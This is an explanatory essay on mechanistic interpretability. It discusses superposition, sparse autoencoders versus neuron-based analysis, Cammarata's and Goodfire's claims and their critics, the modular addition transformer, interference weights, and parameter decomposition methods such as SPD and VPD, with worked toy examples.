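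A second algorithm, identical to the first but with that exception written in, describes the network perfectly, and by that description the network made no error. We can say that it misrepresented the faces only if we prefer the first algorithm, which is simpler but less accurate. Geiger and colleagues give two reasons for preferring it: simple algorithms tend to predict better, and a larger system might treat the wrong answer as an error and correct it. The second reason concerns facts about the system, but the first depends partly on what interpreters want from an explanation. If we count the answer as an error for the first reason, the interpreter has chosen the content.

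### Whether the explanation is already inside

The Explanatory View Hypothesis is the most confident recent statement of the view that interpreters discover what they report. In *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025) propose that networks which perform well on new data contain implicit explanations of their own behaviour, and that researchers can extract them. They call the ideal version the "ur-explanation", which explains a network's behaviour on a given range of inputs in terms of the structures it has learned.

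An interpretation can therefore be right or wrong about a network. An explanation is behaviourally faithful if it produces the same outputs as the network, and explanatorily faithful if its intermediate steps also match the network's, layer by layer. "Count the inputs that are on, then subtract 2 if both are" is behaviourally faithful to both XOR networks on the four standard cases. It is explanatorily faithful only to the counting network, because on (1, 1) the comparing network's hidden neurons are both at zero and don't represent a count.

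Ayonrinde and Jaburi argue for the hypothesis by adapting the "no miracles" argument from the philosophy of science, which holds that the success of scientific theories would be a miracle if the theories weren't at least roughly true. They argue that networks' accurate predictions about new cases would likewise be a miracle if the networks' internal structures didn't roughly correspond to structures in the world. They then apply the argument to the researcher's explanation of a network. In their view, the explanation probably matches the ur-explanation if it correctly predicts the activations at each layer and interventions confirm that those activations are representations by Harding's conditions.

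The argument is a good reason to expect structure in a successful network, but a weaker reason to expect a particular content, since the nine weights succeed equally well at tracking a lamp and at tracking disagreement between examiners. Ayonrinde and Jaburi also state that the ur-explanation is unique, which a network's success can't establish. Layer-by-layer matching doesn't pick out a single explanation worth having either. A full record of the network's arithmetic matches perfectly, and they describe such a record as seldom a good explanation.

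*Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* argues against the assumption that every network has one true decomposition, though it doesn't name Ayonrinde and Jaburi. Biologists explain the same animal in terms of organs, cells and molecules, and they don't regard one level as the real mechanism. A neuron firing, which a neuroscientist treats as a single event, is itself the result of ion channels opening and closing. Similarly, sparse autoencoders find more or fewer features in a network depending on the experimenter's settings. This variation, which researchers have usually treated as a defect of the method, is one only if there is a correct number of features. The paper recommends judging decompositions by how well they support understanding, prediction and intervention.

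Ayonrinde and Jaburi concede much of this. They accept that the best explanation depends on the interpreter's starting concepts and goals. They also endorse a maxim that one can interpret a network only at a given precision and by a given measure of precision. They offer no argument for their further conjecture that people can understand everything important in a network, so a network might still contain an explanation that nobody could follow.

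There is still dispute over whether one accurate description is privileged over the others, and little evidence that one is. One researcher might report that h2 subtracts 2 from the output when both inputs are on. Another might describe the hidden layer as a single unit that turns a count into a yes or no. Both reports are true of the counting network and false of the comparing one, so both researchers have discovered something about the weights, but they have also chosen how finely to describe them.

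## Choosing the parts: neurons or learned features

Researchers have to decide what a network's parts are before they can say what any part does. The XOR network's hidden layer can be divided in at least two ways. One way is to treat each neuron as a part, which makes the output h1 − 2·h2. Another is to use directions as the parts, such as h1 − h2 for "at least one input is on" and h2 for "both inputs are on". Subtracting the second from the first gives the same output, because (h1 − h2) − h2 = h1 − 2·h2. Many people would find "at least one but not both" the better explanation of XOR, although no neuron computes "at least one".

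Taking neurons as the parts assumes that they are natural units because the ReLU acts on each one separately. The weights give this assumption some support. Reordering or rescaling the neurons leaves the function unchanged, but blending them before the ReLU usually changes it, so the neuron axes are a property of the network rather than the observer's choice.

Treating directions as the parts of a network assumes that the network represents a property by adding a fixed vector to its activations, with a longer vector meaning more of the property. In *Do Not Rely on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, Hewitt (2026) found a single vector that steers a language model towards four different tasks depending on how strongly it is applied, so a direction need not keep one meaning at every length. Hewitt also found pairs of vectors that steer towards one task each when applied separately, but towards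 an unrelated task when added together. Hewitt searched for these vectors deliberately, and the model may never produce them on ordinary text.

Many neurons are polysemantic, meaning that each responds to more than one thing, so neurons are not the obvious choice of parts. For several years, most researchers attributed polysemanticity to superposition.

### Three features in two dimensions

Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, studied the idea in very small networks. Three features and two dimensions are enough to show how it works. Suppose a network must pass three features, each on (1) or off (0), through a layer that holds only two numbers. It can give each feature a direction of length 1, with 120 degrees between them:

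A = (1, 0)

B = (−0.5, 0.87)

C = (−0.5, −0.87)

The layer holds the sum of the directions of the features that are on. To read a feature back, the next layer multiplies each of this layer's two numbers by the matching number in that feature's direction, adds the products and applies a ReLU. When only A is on, the sums are 1 for A and −0.5 each for B and C, and the ReLU turns both negative values into zero.

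| Features on | The layer holds | Readings for A, B, C |
|---|---|---|
| A | (1, 0) | 1, 0, 0 |
| A and B | (0.5, 0.87) | 0.5, 0.5, 0 |
| A, B and C | (0, 0) | 0, 0, 0 |

The network recovers a feature perfectly when no other feature is on. When two are on, it recovers each at half strength, and when all three are on, they cancel out. The triangle arrangement therefore helps only if the features are sparse, meaning rarely on. If each is on in 5% of inputs, independently of the others, two or more are on together in only 0.7% of inputs, and the average squared error is 0.004. Giving A and B a number each and dropping C would raise the error to 0.05. If each feature is on half the time, the error is 0.56 with the triangle and 0.5 with C dropped, so the network does better without superposition.

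Elhage and colleagues found a similarly abrupt switch in the toy networks they trained, whose features formed triangles, pentagons and other regular shapes. They also wrote that it was very unclear how much of this applies to real networks. Packing in more features causes other errors. Astral Codex Ten's *God Help Us, Let's Try To Understand AI Monosemanticity* describes five concepts sharing two neurons, where "dog" and "heart" together can look like "apple".

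In the triangle, the layer's first number is 1 for A and −0.5 for B or C, so anyone studying that number alone would find it polysemantic. The reverse inference, from polysemanticity to superposition, is weaker. *superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* lists three other explanations for polysemantic neurons. One is that the features lie between the neuron axes without outnumbering the neurons. Something similar happens in the XOR network if we take "at least one" and "both" as its features. The neuron h1 is their sum, so it responds to each of them, even though there are two neurons for the two features.

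### How a sparse autoencoder works

If a layer holds more features than neurons, researchers have to find the directions that represent those features. A sparse autoencoder does this by learning to rewrite each activation vector as a sum of a few directions from a large dictionary.

1. *Data.* Researchers run the original network on many inputs and record the activation vector a at one layer. The original weights stay fixed from here on.
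2. *Encoder.* Each latent i has its own weights eᵢ and bias bᵢ, and its activation is fᵢ = ReLU(eᵢ·a + bᵢ). There are usually many more latents than neurons.
3. *Dictionary.* Each latent also has a direction dᵢ of length 1. The autoencoder multiplies each direction by its latent's activation and adds the results to a constant vector c, which gives the reconstruction â = f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + … + c.
4. *Loss.* Gradient descent adjusts all these weights to reduce |a − â|² + λ(f₁ + f₂ + …). The first term is the reconstruction error and the second is the sparsity penalty, whose weight λ the researcher chooses. Some versions drop the penalty and keep only the k most active latents on each input.

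The directions need a fixed length because the autoencoder could otherwise reduce the penalty by halving a latent's activation and doubling the length of its direction. ReLU networks can be rescaled in the same way.

The sparsity rule can determine which directions an autoencoder learns. Suppose that only one of A, B and C is ever on at a time. A dictionary containing those three directions reconstructs the layer perfectly. So does a dictionary of four directions that point right, left, up and down, but it needs two latents for B, with activations of 0.5 and 0.87. With λ = 0.1, the average sparsity penalty per input is 0.1 for the three-direction dictionary and 0.124 for the four-direction one. Since both reconstruct the layer perfectly, the autoencoder learns A, B and C only because its designers chose to reward short descriptions.

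The reward for using few latents can also produce unwanted features. An input that shows a poodle might need one latent for "dog" and another for "poodle". Building the dog direction into the poodle latent lets the dog latent stay off, so fewer latents are active. The dog latent then represents only dogs other than poodles. Researchers call this feature absorption. In feature splitting, a larger dictionary replaces one general latent with several specific ones. *A Geometric View for Understanding Concept Learning and Neuron Interpretation* (Zhang, Lin and colleagues, 2026) treats a concept as a set of data points, and learning it as matching that set with the inputs on which a latent is active. The paper shows that the matching need not agree in both directions. For example, the latent that best fits "dog" may fit "animal" better.

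### The case for learned features, 2022 to 2024

A well-known polysemantic neuron in the 2014 image classifier InceptionV1 responds to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. In *Zoom In* (2020), Olah, Cammarata and colleagues described a circuit in the same network in which a car detector's signal appeared to spread into a set of neurons that detect dogs. They took this as evidence that the network stored "car" among neurons that detect other things.

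Neurons in language models also proved hard to interpret. In *Towards Monosemanticity*, Anthropic (2023) argued that the neuron, though the obvious unit of computation, is not a natural unit for human understanding. The median neuron in the small model it studied scored 0 out of 14 for interpretability, meaning the rater couldn't form any hypothesis about it. The same year, OpenAI used a language model to explain neurons and found about 1.7% of them interpretable by its most generous measure.

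Learned features looked much better than neurons. Researchers scaled sparse autoencoders up to frontier models in 2024, then built a variant called the transcoder, which imitates what a layer does to its input instead of copying the layer's activations. According to *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (2026), researchers preferred these tools mainly because their features scored higher than neurons on automated tests of interpretability. Neurons also did worse than principal components, the directions along which activations vary most, in AlexNet, an early image classifier. *Neuron-Based Explanations of Neural Networks Sacrifice Completeness and Interpretability* (2025) found that principal components gave more complete explanations that were easier to understand.

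Some researchers doubted learned features from the start. In *Lucius Bushnaq's Shortform*, Bushnaq (2024) pointed out that replacing a language model's activations with an autoencoder's reconstruction usually made it perform like a model trained with less than a tenth or even a hundredth of the computing power. Bushnaq thought this was obscured in papers that reported the loss on a linear scale, where a rise from 1.5 to 2.0 looks no worse than one from 4.5 to 5.0. The commenter leogao agreed about the measure but also wanted to judge autoencoders on how explainable their latents are. Neel Nanda, who leads interpretability work at Google DeepMind, replied that nobody really knew how to evaluate them. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues, 2025) lists sparse autoencoders among the methods that can give plausible explanations of untrained networks.

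Researchers were also testing new dictionaries mostly against other dictionaries, so the improvement over plain neurons was unknown, according to *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026). The paper found that about a hundred neurons were enough to control how a language model matches verbs to their subjects.

### Cammarata's rereading of the standard examples

In October 2026, Cammarata, one of the people behind the original evidence, withdrew it. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, Cammarata argues that superposition was the wrong explanation for InceptionV1 and that researchers can study most neurons directly. Cammarata describes the essay as informal and as a working hypothesis. Cammarata works at Goodfire, which sells interpretability tools and so has a commercial interest in networks being legible.

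The new reading is that the cat-and-car neuron detects a V shape. Gao Yunyi (高允毅, 2026), in *推翻一切！Nick Cammarata 万字长文宣告*, a Chinese press report on the essay, explains how Cammarata's team reached it. The older method generated an image that activated a neuron as strongly as possible, and it tended to fill the image with bits of cat and dog because the training set contained so many cats and dogs. The team kept the generated images closer to real ones, and also looked at what suppressed the neuron most. Fox faces, flames and the jets of a fireboat activated it, while balls, wheels and round faces suppressed it. The fireboat is evidence that "V shape" is more than a phrase vague enough to cover cats and cars, because it is neither, yet one would predict from the label that its jets activate the neuron.

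The "dog neurons" in the car circuit turned out to respond to things that face the camera and look the same on both sides, which is true of cars as well as dogs. If the network had stored "car" in that combination of neurons, some later neuron would have to extract it, and Cammarata found none that did. Cammarata also knows of no other published circuit of the same kind.

The essay attributes the hard-to-interpret neurons in InceptionV1's late layers to its architecture. In a network with newer design features but the same size and training data, 99 to 100% of the neurons in the last layer were easy to interpret, compared with almost none in InceptionV1. But the original evidence came from the older architecture, which still produces hard-to-interpret late layers when retrained, although Cammarata reports that even its least interpretable neurons come to respond to related things rather than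 random ones.

Cammarata calls this growth recursive generalization. In one language model, a neuron that began by detecting "iy" came to detect "diy", and then "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". The three make sense as a sequence, but someone who saw only the finished neuron could reasonably call it polysemantic. Here the interpretation depends partly on the training history, as in historical theories of content.

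In a more direct test of superposition, according to Gao, Cammarata cut a layer of InceptionV1 from 480 neurons to 10 and retrained the network from scratch. Each of the ten neurons was interpretable but broader than before, and one "curves and rings" neuron replaced ten curve detectors. If networks combine unrelated features when they have too few neurons, these neurons should have been hard to interpret, so the result counts against superposition in that layer. But curves appear in nearly every photograph, and the triangle calculation predicts that a network won't superpose common features, so a layer full of rare features would be a harder test.

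Cammarata's essay gives rough estimates for Qwen3-32B, a language model from Alibaba, based on preliminary audits. The gated neurons in modern models can have strongly positive or strongly negative activations, and Cammarata counts these two ends, or poles, separately. About 90% of poles have one main job, about 7% have two related jobs, and 2 to 4% are not yet understood. The percentages depend on the threshold for counting weak activations and on what counts as one job. For example, a neuron for the Titanic also responds weakly to stories of other voyages and to steam engines. Cammarata thinks a single score matters little and included one because early readers wanted a number.

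The essay impressed some researchers but not others. *Goodfire researcher's 26,000-word post claims AI models may be easier to understand* (2026), a news report, says Chris Potts of Stanford considers the essay little more than a hunch. It also reports an objection from Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center, who estimates that people understand less than 0.01% of a top model's inner workings. Hilton's figure doesn't contradict Cammarata's, because someone could know what nearly every neuron does and still not know how the neurons together produce an answer.

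### Sparse neurons and their descriptions

The companion paper, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), also comes from Goodfire and has Cammarata as a co-author. It reports measurements on Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model. Such a model sends each token (a word or piece of a word) to a few of its many groups of neurons, called experts. For each token, the researchers kept the 320 strongest of the 4,096 neurons in the chosen experts at each layer and set the other 92.2% to zero. This raised the model's loss by 2.9%.

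The researchers then traced what drives each neuron and what later parts do with its output, and grouped its uses into "modes". Most neurons had only one mode, or one that mattered far more than the rest. AI agents wrote descriptions of the neurons. Using a neuron's description, a second model could tell passages that activate the neuron from random text with 95% accuracy. Random text is an easy contrast, though, and a loose description such as "sailing" would often pass. Replacing a deleted neuron's values with ones guessed from its description undid 73% of the damage that could be undone. The researchers acknowledge that some neurons really are polysemantic.

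Sparsity of this kind isn't automatic, so the researchers included baselines with random directions. Suppose one neuron in a layer of four is active, so the activations are (1, 0, 0, 0). The same state can be described along four perpendicular directions, each combining all four neurons with weights of equal size, and it then has a value of size 0.5 along every direction. Deleting the three inactive neurons' values changes nothing, but deleting three of the blended values removes three quarters of the squared length. If a model still works with most of its neuron values deleted, and does worse when the same is done with random directions, the result reflects something particular to neurons.

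Critics have gone after the thresholds and the choice of model. inneratom-ai (2026), in *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, points out that Goodfire's figure leaves out the shared expert, a group of neurons that processes every token. Counting it, the model keeps about 18% of its active neurons and not 7.8%. The same post allowed 23 open models the same 2.9% rise in loss. Larger models needed a smaller share of their neurons (in Google's Gemma 3 family it fell from 37.9% to 21.5%) but a larger number of them:

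| Model family | Sizes (parameters) | Neurons kept per token | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | 270 million to 27 billion | 14,000 to 286,000 | 20.5× |
| Qwen3 | 0.6 to 14 billion | 31,000 to 187,000 | 6.1× |
| OLMo | 1 to 7 billion | 45,000 to 105,000 | 2.3× |
| Granite | 2 to 8 billion | 121,000 to 170,000 | 1.4× |

A person can't read an account of one token that involves 286,000 neurons, however clear each neuron is. Bushnaq's complaint about autoencoders applies here too, since a 2.9% rise in loss may reflect a good deal of lost ability, though Tigges and colleagues describe the effect on capabilities as modest.

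Strong activations may also make neurons look easier to describe than they are. Tigges and colleagues find that neurons have most of their influence in the top and bottom 3% of their activations, and that descriptions fit best there. *Neurons Speak in Ranges* (2026) found that even the neurons most closely tied to a concept were consistently polysemantic, with different concepts occupying different ranges of activation, so someone who looks only at the top range could miss the other concepts. In *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, testingthewaters (2026) asks which texts Goodfire used, and suggests trying gibberish, attempts to get round a model's safeguards, and patterns that the model has to learn from the prompt. Ordinary text is an easier test, because a reader can often guess what the model will do from the prompt alone.

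### What a neuron adds to the output

Most of this evidence concerns what activates a neuron. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, written in a fellowship programme at Anthropic, Shone and Dunlap (2026) studied instead what a neuron contributes. For each token, a transformer keeps a running sum called the residual stream, and every layer adds to it. A neuron always adds the same vector, multiplied by its activation, so its contribution varies only in size and sign.

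Neuron 2,760 in layer 28 of Meta's Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct is active both for a prompt about a password-cracking tool, John the Ripper, and for one about the author of the fourth Gospel, John. In both cases, the neuron pushes the model's output toward "John". An existing automated description, based on when the neuron is active, doesn't mention the name. Judged by its inputs alone, the neuron looks like a clear case of polysemanticity. The information and use principles therefore give different answers about this neuron, and only the use principle gives a simple one.

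Shone and Dunlap found a neuron contributing two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled. They identified the concepts with the J-lens, which estimates how a small change at one layer affects the model's final output, averaged over many positions in text. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026) explain in *Circuits Updates* that some positions make this average noisy. The J-lens produces a list of tokens, so the 1% figure covers only concepts that tokens can express. It also depends on somebody's judgement of which concepts are unrelated.

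Shone and Dunlap also looked at how models recall facts. They usually had to change many neurons to make a model get a fact wrong, which fits Ramsey, Stich and Garon's 1990 claim that networks don't store facts one by one. But the neurons involved generally stood for concepts related to the fact. Ramsey, Stich and Garon didn't consider that a fact could be spread across many neurons and still be readable.

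### How much the second model contributes

The dispute matters because a sparse autoencoder is itself a trained network. Its latents depend on its dictionary size, sparsity rule and random starting weights, so researchers who label a latent are labelling something they trained. Neurons are already part of the network being studied, and if they are legible, less of the meaning in an interpretation comes from the autoencoder.

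*Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* comes closest to measuring that contribution. Many transcoder features had nearly the same direction and pattern of activity as single neurons. The other features changed when the researchers retrained the transcoder from a different random start, so they depend at least partly on the training run. But they also represented many interpretable concepts that no single neuron did.

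The parts also depend on the type of second model, so two researchers could find different parts in the same layer. *Sparse Transformer* (2026) compared two types, transcoders and sparse autoencoders, on a network designed so that each layer of neurons adds up a few known vectors, which both methods are supposed to recover. On average, the transcoder's directions were 52.6% closer to the known vectors than the sparse autoencoder's.

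Neurons can't be the parts throughout the network, because the residual stream has none. It is a running sum without a ReLU, and apart from some details of normalisation, rotating its axes and the surrounding weights together wouldn't change what the model does. Linsefors (2026, *I don't expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*) doesn't expect superposition in the neurons but expects something like it in the residual stream, because compression is much more necessary there and superposition everywhere would create too much interference. Linsefors also cites a count of working parameter components (pieces that add up to the original weights) that is lower than the number of neurons. If Linsefors is right, the triangle describes the residual stream, and learned dictionaries remain useful for interpreting it.

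Working with neurons also has a practical drawback. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, neurons selected without further training usually detected harmful text less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples. The interpreter also still has to make choices. Tigges and colleagues, for example, had to decide how strong an activation must be to count and how similar two uses must be to share a mode. But a neuron, unlike a dictionary's latents, stays the same when researchers make different choices, so they can disagree about what it does while still studying the same neuron.

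## Reading the weights themselves

Most interpretability methods run a network on many inputs and study its activations, so their findings cover only those inputs. A fact read from the weights holds for every input. In the XOR network, for instance, we can calculate the point at which h2 switches on from its bias and incoming weights, without running the network.

Reading the weights of a trained network is harder. A weight is hard to interpret until we understand both of the parts it connects, and in a transformer the parts that people can interpret, such as tokens and neurons, are often separated by several matrices. Weights show how strongly one part influences another, but not whether that influence passes through the next ReLU on real inputs.

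### A transformer that adds on a circle

*Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability* (Nanda, Chan and colleagues, 2023) describes the best-known full case, a small transformer trained to add modulo 113. Addition modulo 113 wraps around like the hours on a clock, so 112 + 1 gives 0. The network had one layer, with 512 ReLU neurons and four attention heads (which move information between positions in the input). It trained on 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs of numbers. It soon memorised those pairs, but it got the others right only after about 10,000 passes through the training data.

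The trained network turns numbers into angles. The method is easiest to follow on an ordinary clock, where each hour is 30 degrees. Adding 5 hours to 9 o'clock takes three steps.

1. Look up the cosine and sine of each angle. The 9 is at 270 degrees, which gives (0, −1), and the 5 is at 150 degrees, which gives (−0.87, 0.5).
2. Combine them with two trigonometric identities, cos(A + B) = cos A·cos B − sin A·sin B and sin(A + B) = sin A·cos B + cos A·sin B. The result is (0.5, 0.87), the point at 60 degrees.
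3. Score every possible answer C with a third identity, cos(A + B − C) = cos(A + B)·cos C + sin(A + B)·sin C. The score reaches its maximum of 1 at 60 degrees, which is 2 o'clock.

If all 113 numbers were on one circle, the neighbours of the right answer would score 0.998, too close to the right answer's 1. The network therefore uses five circles. On each, adding 1 moves the point by k/113 of a full turn, where k is 14, 35, 41, 42 or 52. An answer that is 8 too high still scores 0.998 on the first circle, because eight steps of 14/113 make 112/113 of a turn, but it scores −0.99 on the second. If the five circles count equally, the right answer totals 5 and this wrong one 1.4.

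The first step is visible in the embedding matrix, a table that gives each input number a list of 128 values. Nanda and colleagues applied a Fourier transform to this table, which rewrites a sequence of values as a sum of waves. The trained table had significant amounts of only six of the 56 possible frequencies, whereas random values would have needed all of them. Later parts of the network used five of the six.

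The third step is visible in the weights at the output end. Two matrices connect the neurons to the 113 answer scores, and with no non-linear step between them, they multiply into a single 113-by-512 table. Such a table can contain up to 113 independent patterns, but ten of them, a cosine and a sine for each of the five frequencies, reproduced this one with an error of less than 0.55% of its overall magnitude.

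The second step requires multiplying cosines, which the attention heads and neurons do. To study this step, Nanda and colleagues needed activations as well as weights. They ran the network and measured the neurons' activity along the ten directions that the output table reads. Along one of them, they found 44.6·cos A·cos B − 43.6·sin A·sin B, which is close to the identity, in which the two coefficients are equal in size. Across the ten directions, the identities accounted for 93 to 98% of the variation.

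They also tested the account by ablation. Removing the five frequencies reduced the network to guessing, while removing all the others slightly improved it. Replacing the network's scores with a weighted sum of the five cosines even cut its loss on new pairs from 2.4 × 10⁻⁷ to 4.7 × 10⁻⁸. The weights therefore hold a little that the algorithm doesn't need and that makes the answers slightly worse. (Other networks trained on this task learn a different algorithm, so the result isn't a general account of how networks add.)

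### Weights that look disordered in the wrong order

The researchers chose the Fourier transform themselves, and the choice of coordinates can determine whether weights look orderly. When researchers examined networks trained on modular multiplication in the same way, they found that the networks used nearly every frequency. This suggested that multiplication relied on a different and less interpretable algorithm.

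*The Discrete-Log Clock* (2026) traces the disorder to the choice of transform. Modulo a prime p, every whole number from 1 to p − 1 is a power of some fixed number. For example, the powers of 3 modulo 7, starting with 3⁰, are 1, 3, 2, 6, 4 and 5. To multiply 2 by 6 modulo 7, we can add their exponents, 2 and 3, and look up 3⁵. The result is 5, which is the remainder when 12 is divided by 7.

Multiplication thus becomes addition when the numbers are ordered by their exponents. In that order, the embedding of a one-layer transformer trained to multiply modulo 113 has only a few frequencies, and the transformer's neurons fall into clean groups. Reordering the numbers doesn't change the network, so a table of weights that looks like noise is weak evidence that a network has no readable algorithm. The reader may not have found the right coordinates. Mathematicians already knew them in these two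 cases, but nobody knows them for language.

### Virtual weights and interference

The 113-by-512 table in the addition network consists of virtual weights. A virtual weight comes from multiplying the matrices between two readable parts. In a language model, the residual stream, which is not itself readable, usually separates those parts. If one part adds the vector w to the stream and a later part reads the stream along the vector r, the virtual weight from the first to the second is r·w, the sum of the products of their matching numbers.

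The stream has far fewer dimensions than features, so many of these vectors have to overlap. In the triangle of features A, B and C in two dimensions, for example, a part that writes A has a virtual weight of −0.5 to any later part that reads B. This weight arises because three directions can't all be at right angles in a plane, not because A is evidence against B.

In *A Toy Model of Interference Weights*, Olah, Turner and Conerly (2025) studied such by-products, which they call interference weights, in very small networks. They consider these weights a central obstacle to reading a whole model, and their team at Anthropic had been explaining models one prompt at a time mainly to avoid them.

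In *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model*, Turner, Wu and Batson (2026) then looked for interference in a model trained on real text. The model has one layer, 2.9 million weights and a 256-dimensional residual stream. They described its neurons with the latents of a transcoder, then multiplied out every link between tokens, positions, latents and output scores, which produced 331 million virtual weights.

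One of their examples is the word ACETYLCHOLINE, which ends with the tokens "IN" and "E". The largest virtual weight on the direct path from "IN" to the output raises the score of "utions". That token never follows "IN" in the training text, so whenever this weight affects the output, it makes the prediction worse. Someone reading the weights in order of size would start by looking for a useful purpose that this one doesn't have.

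Turner and colleagues used two measures to find such weights. Effectiveness is how much a weight changes the model's output probabilities, averaged over a lot of text. They estimate it as ½·Var(a), where a lists the amount the weight adds to each token's score, and the variance gives likely tokens more influence. Adding 2 to the score of a token with a probability of 0.3 gives an estimate of 0.42, but only 0.002 if the token's probability is 0.001. Helpfulness is how much the loss rises on average when they remove the weight. If the loss falls instead, the weight is harmful.

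The weight from "IN" to "utions" is harmful, and it is about a thousand times less effective than the most effective weights from "IN". Sorting by effectiveness puts "T" first and "E" second, both of which often follow "IN" in capitalised words.

Size is sometimes a good guide. For a latent that is active on Chinese text, the largest virtual weights were also helpful ones. But a latent for the ends of French words had its largest weights on Arabic script, and even after sorting by effectiveness, some harmful weights remained among the helpful ones. The most misleading case was a latent that is active on line breaks. Its largest incoming weights came from positions in the text, which suggested that it tracked progress through the text, but attention supplied almost exactly the opposite amounts, so the two nearly cancelled.

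Removing interference doesn't leave a readable model. When Turner and colleagues deleted the least effective 70% of the virtual weights, loss rose by 0.01 nats (the usual unit of loss for language models). Deleting 85% raised it by 0.07 nats and still left about 50 million weights. In a random sample, nearly half of the weights were helpful on average. The most helpful 2.4% accounted for an estimated 90% of the total helpfulness, but 2.4% is still about 8 million weights, nearly three times as many as the original model has. Turner and colleagues doubt that a better filter would improve much on this, and expect more from finding better coordinates.

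An interference weight, such as the link from "IN" to "utions", has a role in the minimal sense that deleting it changes the output. But training didn't strengthen this link for any benefit it gave the model. On theories that tie content to what training selected, the link therefore has no function, and any meaning a reader finds in it is invented.

### Splitting the weights into components

The analysis of virtual weights takes its parts from elsewhere, either from the architecture or from a learned dictionary. Parameter decomposition looks for parts in the weights. It treats all of a network's weights as one long vector and writes this vector as a sum of others of the same length, called parameter components. Braun, Bushnaq and colleagues (2025), in *Interpretability in Parameter Space*, proposed three requirements, based on the principle that the best description is the shortest:

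- *Faithfulness*: the components add up to the original weights.
- *Minimality*: the network needs as few of them as possible on any one input.
- *Simplicity*: each component involves as little machinery as possible.

The XOR network splits easily into two components. One contains the incoming and outgoing weights of h1, with zeros everywhere else, and the other contains the weights and bias of h2. They add up to the original nine numbers. The input (0, 0) needs neither component, (0, 1) and (1, 0) need only the first, and (1, 1) needs both. Treating the whole network as a single component would also be faithful, but three of the four inputs would then need all of it.

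In this case the components match the neurons, but they don't have to. Braun and colleagues give the example of a model that has stored the fact that the sky is blue. The weights involved may belong to many neurons in several layers and still form one vector. Changing the weights along that vector should affect only the answers that depend on the fact. So a stored fact can be separable if a single component carries it, even where every weight contributes to many answers, as in Ramsey, Stich and Garon's network.

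### From attributions to an adversary

Braun and colleagues' method, attribution-based parameter decomposition (APD), estimates each component's importance for a given input from gradients, which measure how the output responds to small changes in the weights. It then adjusts the k most important components until their sum alone reproduces the network's output. APD recovered the known mechanisms of three toy networks, including one that computes more functions than it has neurons.

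The earlier method was hard to extend. In *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition*, Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey (2025) point out that every component takes as much memory as the whole network, that researchers have to guess k in advance, and that gradient-based estimates of importance are often wrong. Their replacement, SPD, divides each weight matrix into simpler pieces called subcomponents. Each subcomponent is the product of two vectors, u and v, and it reads its input along v and writes its result along u. A matrix can have more subcomponents than rows or columns, which lets the method handle superposition.

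SPD also replaces gradients with a more direct test of importance. For each input, small auxiliary networks predict a causal importance g between 0 and 1 for every subcomponent. Training then multiplies each subcomponent by

m = g + (1 − g)·r

where r is a random number between 0 and 1. If g is 1, the subcomponent stays whole. If g is 0, it can shrink to any fraction of itself, or to nothing. The output has to stay the same either way, while a penalty pushes every g towards 0. An auxiliary network can therefore get away with a low g only if the original network can do without that subcomponent. SPD succeeded on toy networks that had defeated APD.

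Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, applied the approach to a complete language model, though a small one. Their version is called adversarial parameter decomposition, or VPD. As well as drawing r at random, it searches for the values of r that damage the output most. Training minimises a weighted sum of five terms:

- *Adversarial reconstruction*: how far the output moves under the most damaging values of r found.
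- *Stochastic reconstruction*: how far it moves under random values.
- *Importance*: the sum of gᵖ over all subcomponents and positions in the text, for some positive power p.
- *Frequency*: the same gᵖ, multiplied by log₂(1 + the subcomponent's total use). This makes it costly for one subcomponent to do several unrelated jobs.
- *Remainder*: the squared difference between each original matrix and the sum of its subcomponents.

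The XOR network shows why the search for damage is needed. Suppose we add two components to the decomposition, one that raises h1's outgoing weight by 5 and one that lowers it by 5. The components still add up to the right weights, and deleting both new ones changes nothing, so a test that deletes all the supposedly unneeded components together would accept this decomposition. But deleting only the second one changes the output for (0, 1) from 1 to 6. VPD requires the output to stay the same under every combination of full or partial deletions of the supposedly unneeded components.

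Bushnaq and colleagues (2026) describe a more serious failure that this rule prevents. For each training example, someone could invent a component that produces the right output on that example and label it unneeded on all others. The decomposition would reproduce every output, but only as a lookup table with no relation to how the network works. Partly switching on the components for other examples ruins its output. Feature splitting in sparse autoencoders is a milder form of this problem. VPD avoided it, using about the same number of subcomponents however many it was given.

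### What VPD found in a small language model

The model has four layers and 67 million weights. VPD had 38,912 subcomponents available for the model's 24 main matrices and used 9,972. On average, the model needed 205 of these, or 2.1%, at each position in the text.

The researchers compared the resulting models with the original model at earlier stages of its training. A figure of 10%, for example, means the reconstruction predicts text no better than the original did after a tenth of its training.

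| What remains switched on | Loss | Training recovered |
|---|---|---|
| The original weights | 2.71 | 100% |
| All subcomponents | 2.72 | 82% |
| Important ones in full, random fractions of the rest | 2.84 | 27% |
| Only those with importance above 0 | 2.94 | 12% |
| Only those with importance above 0.5 | 3.02 | 8% |

Bushnaq used this measure in 2024 to criticise sparse autoencoders, and the subcomponents marked as important leave out a good deal by that measure. The fairest comparison available is with an autoencoder that recovered 10% when it replaced a single layer of GPT-4, whereas VPD replaces nearly all of a much smaller model.

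Robustness to the adversary was also limited. After the adversary had searched for damaging deletions for 20 steps, the output differed from the original by 0.83 nats. After 160 steps it differed by 25 nats, so nothing useful remained. Bushnaq and colleagues (2026) argue that complete robustness would be the wrong goal, because a strong enough adversary can combine interference from many unused parts into a large error. They do not have a satisfactory answer to how much robustness is enough.

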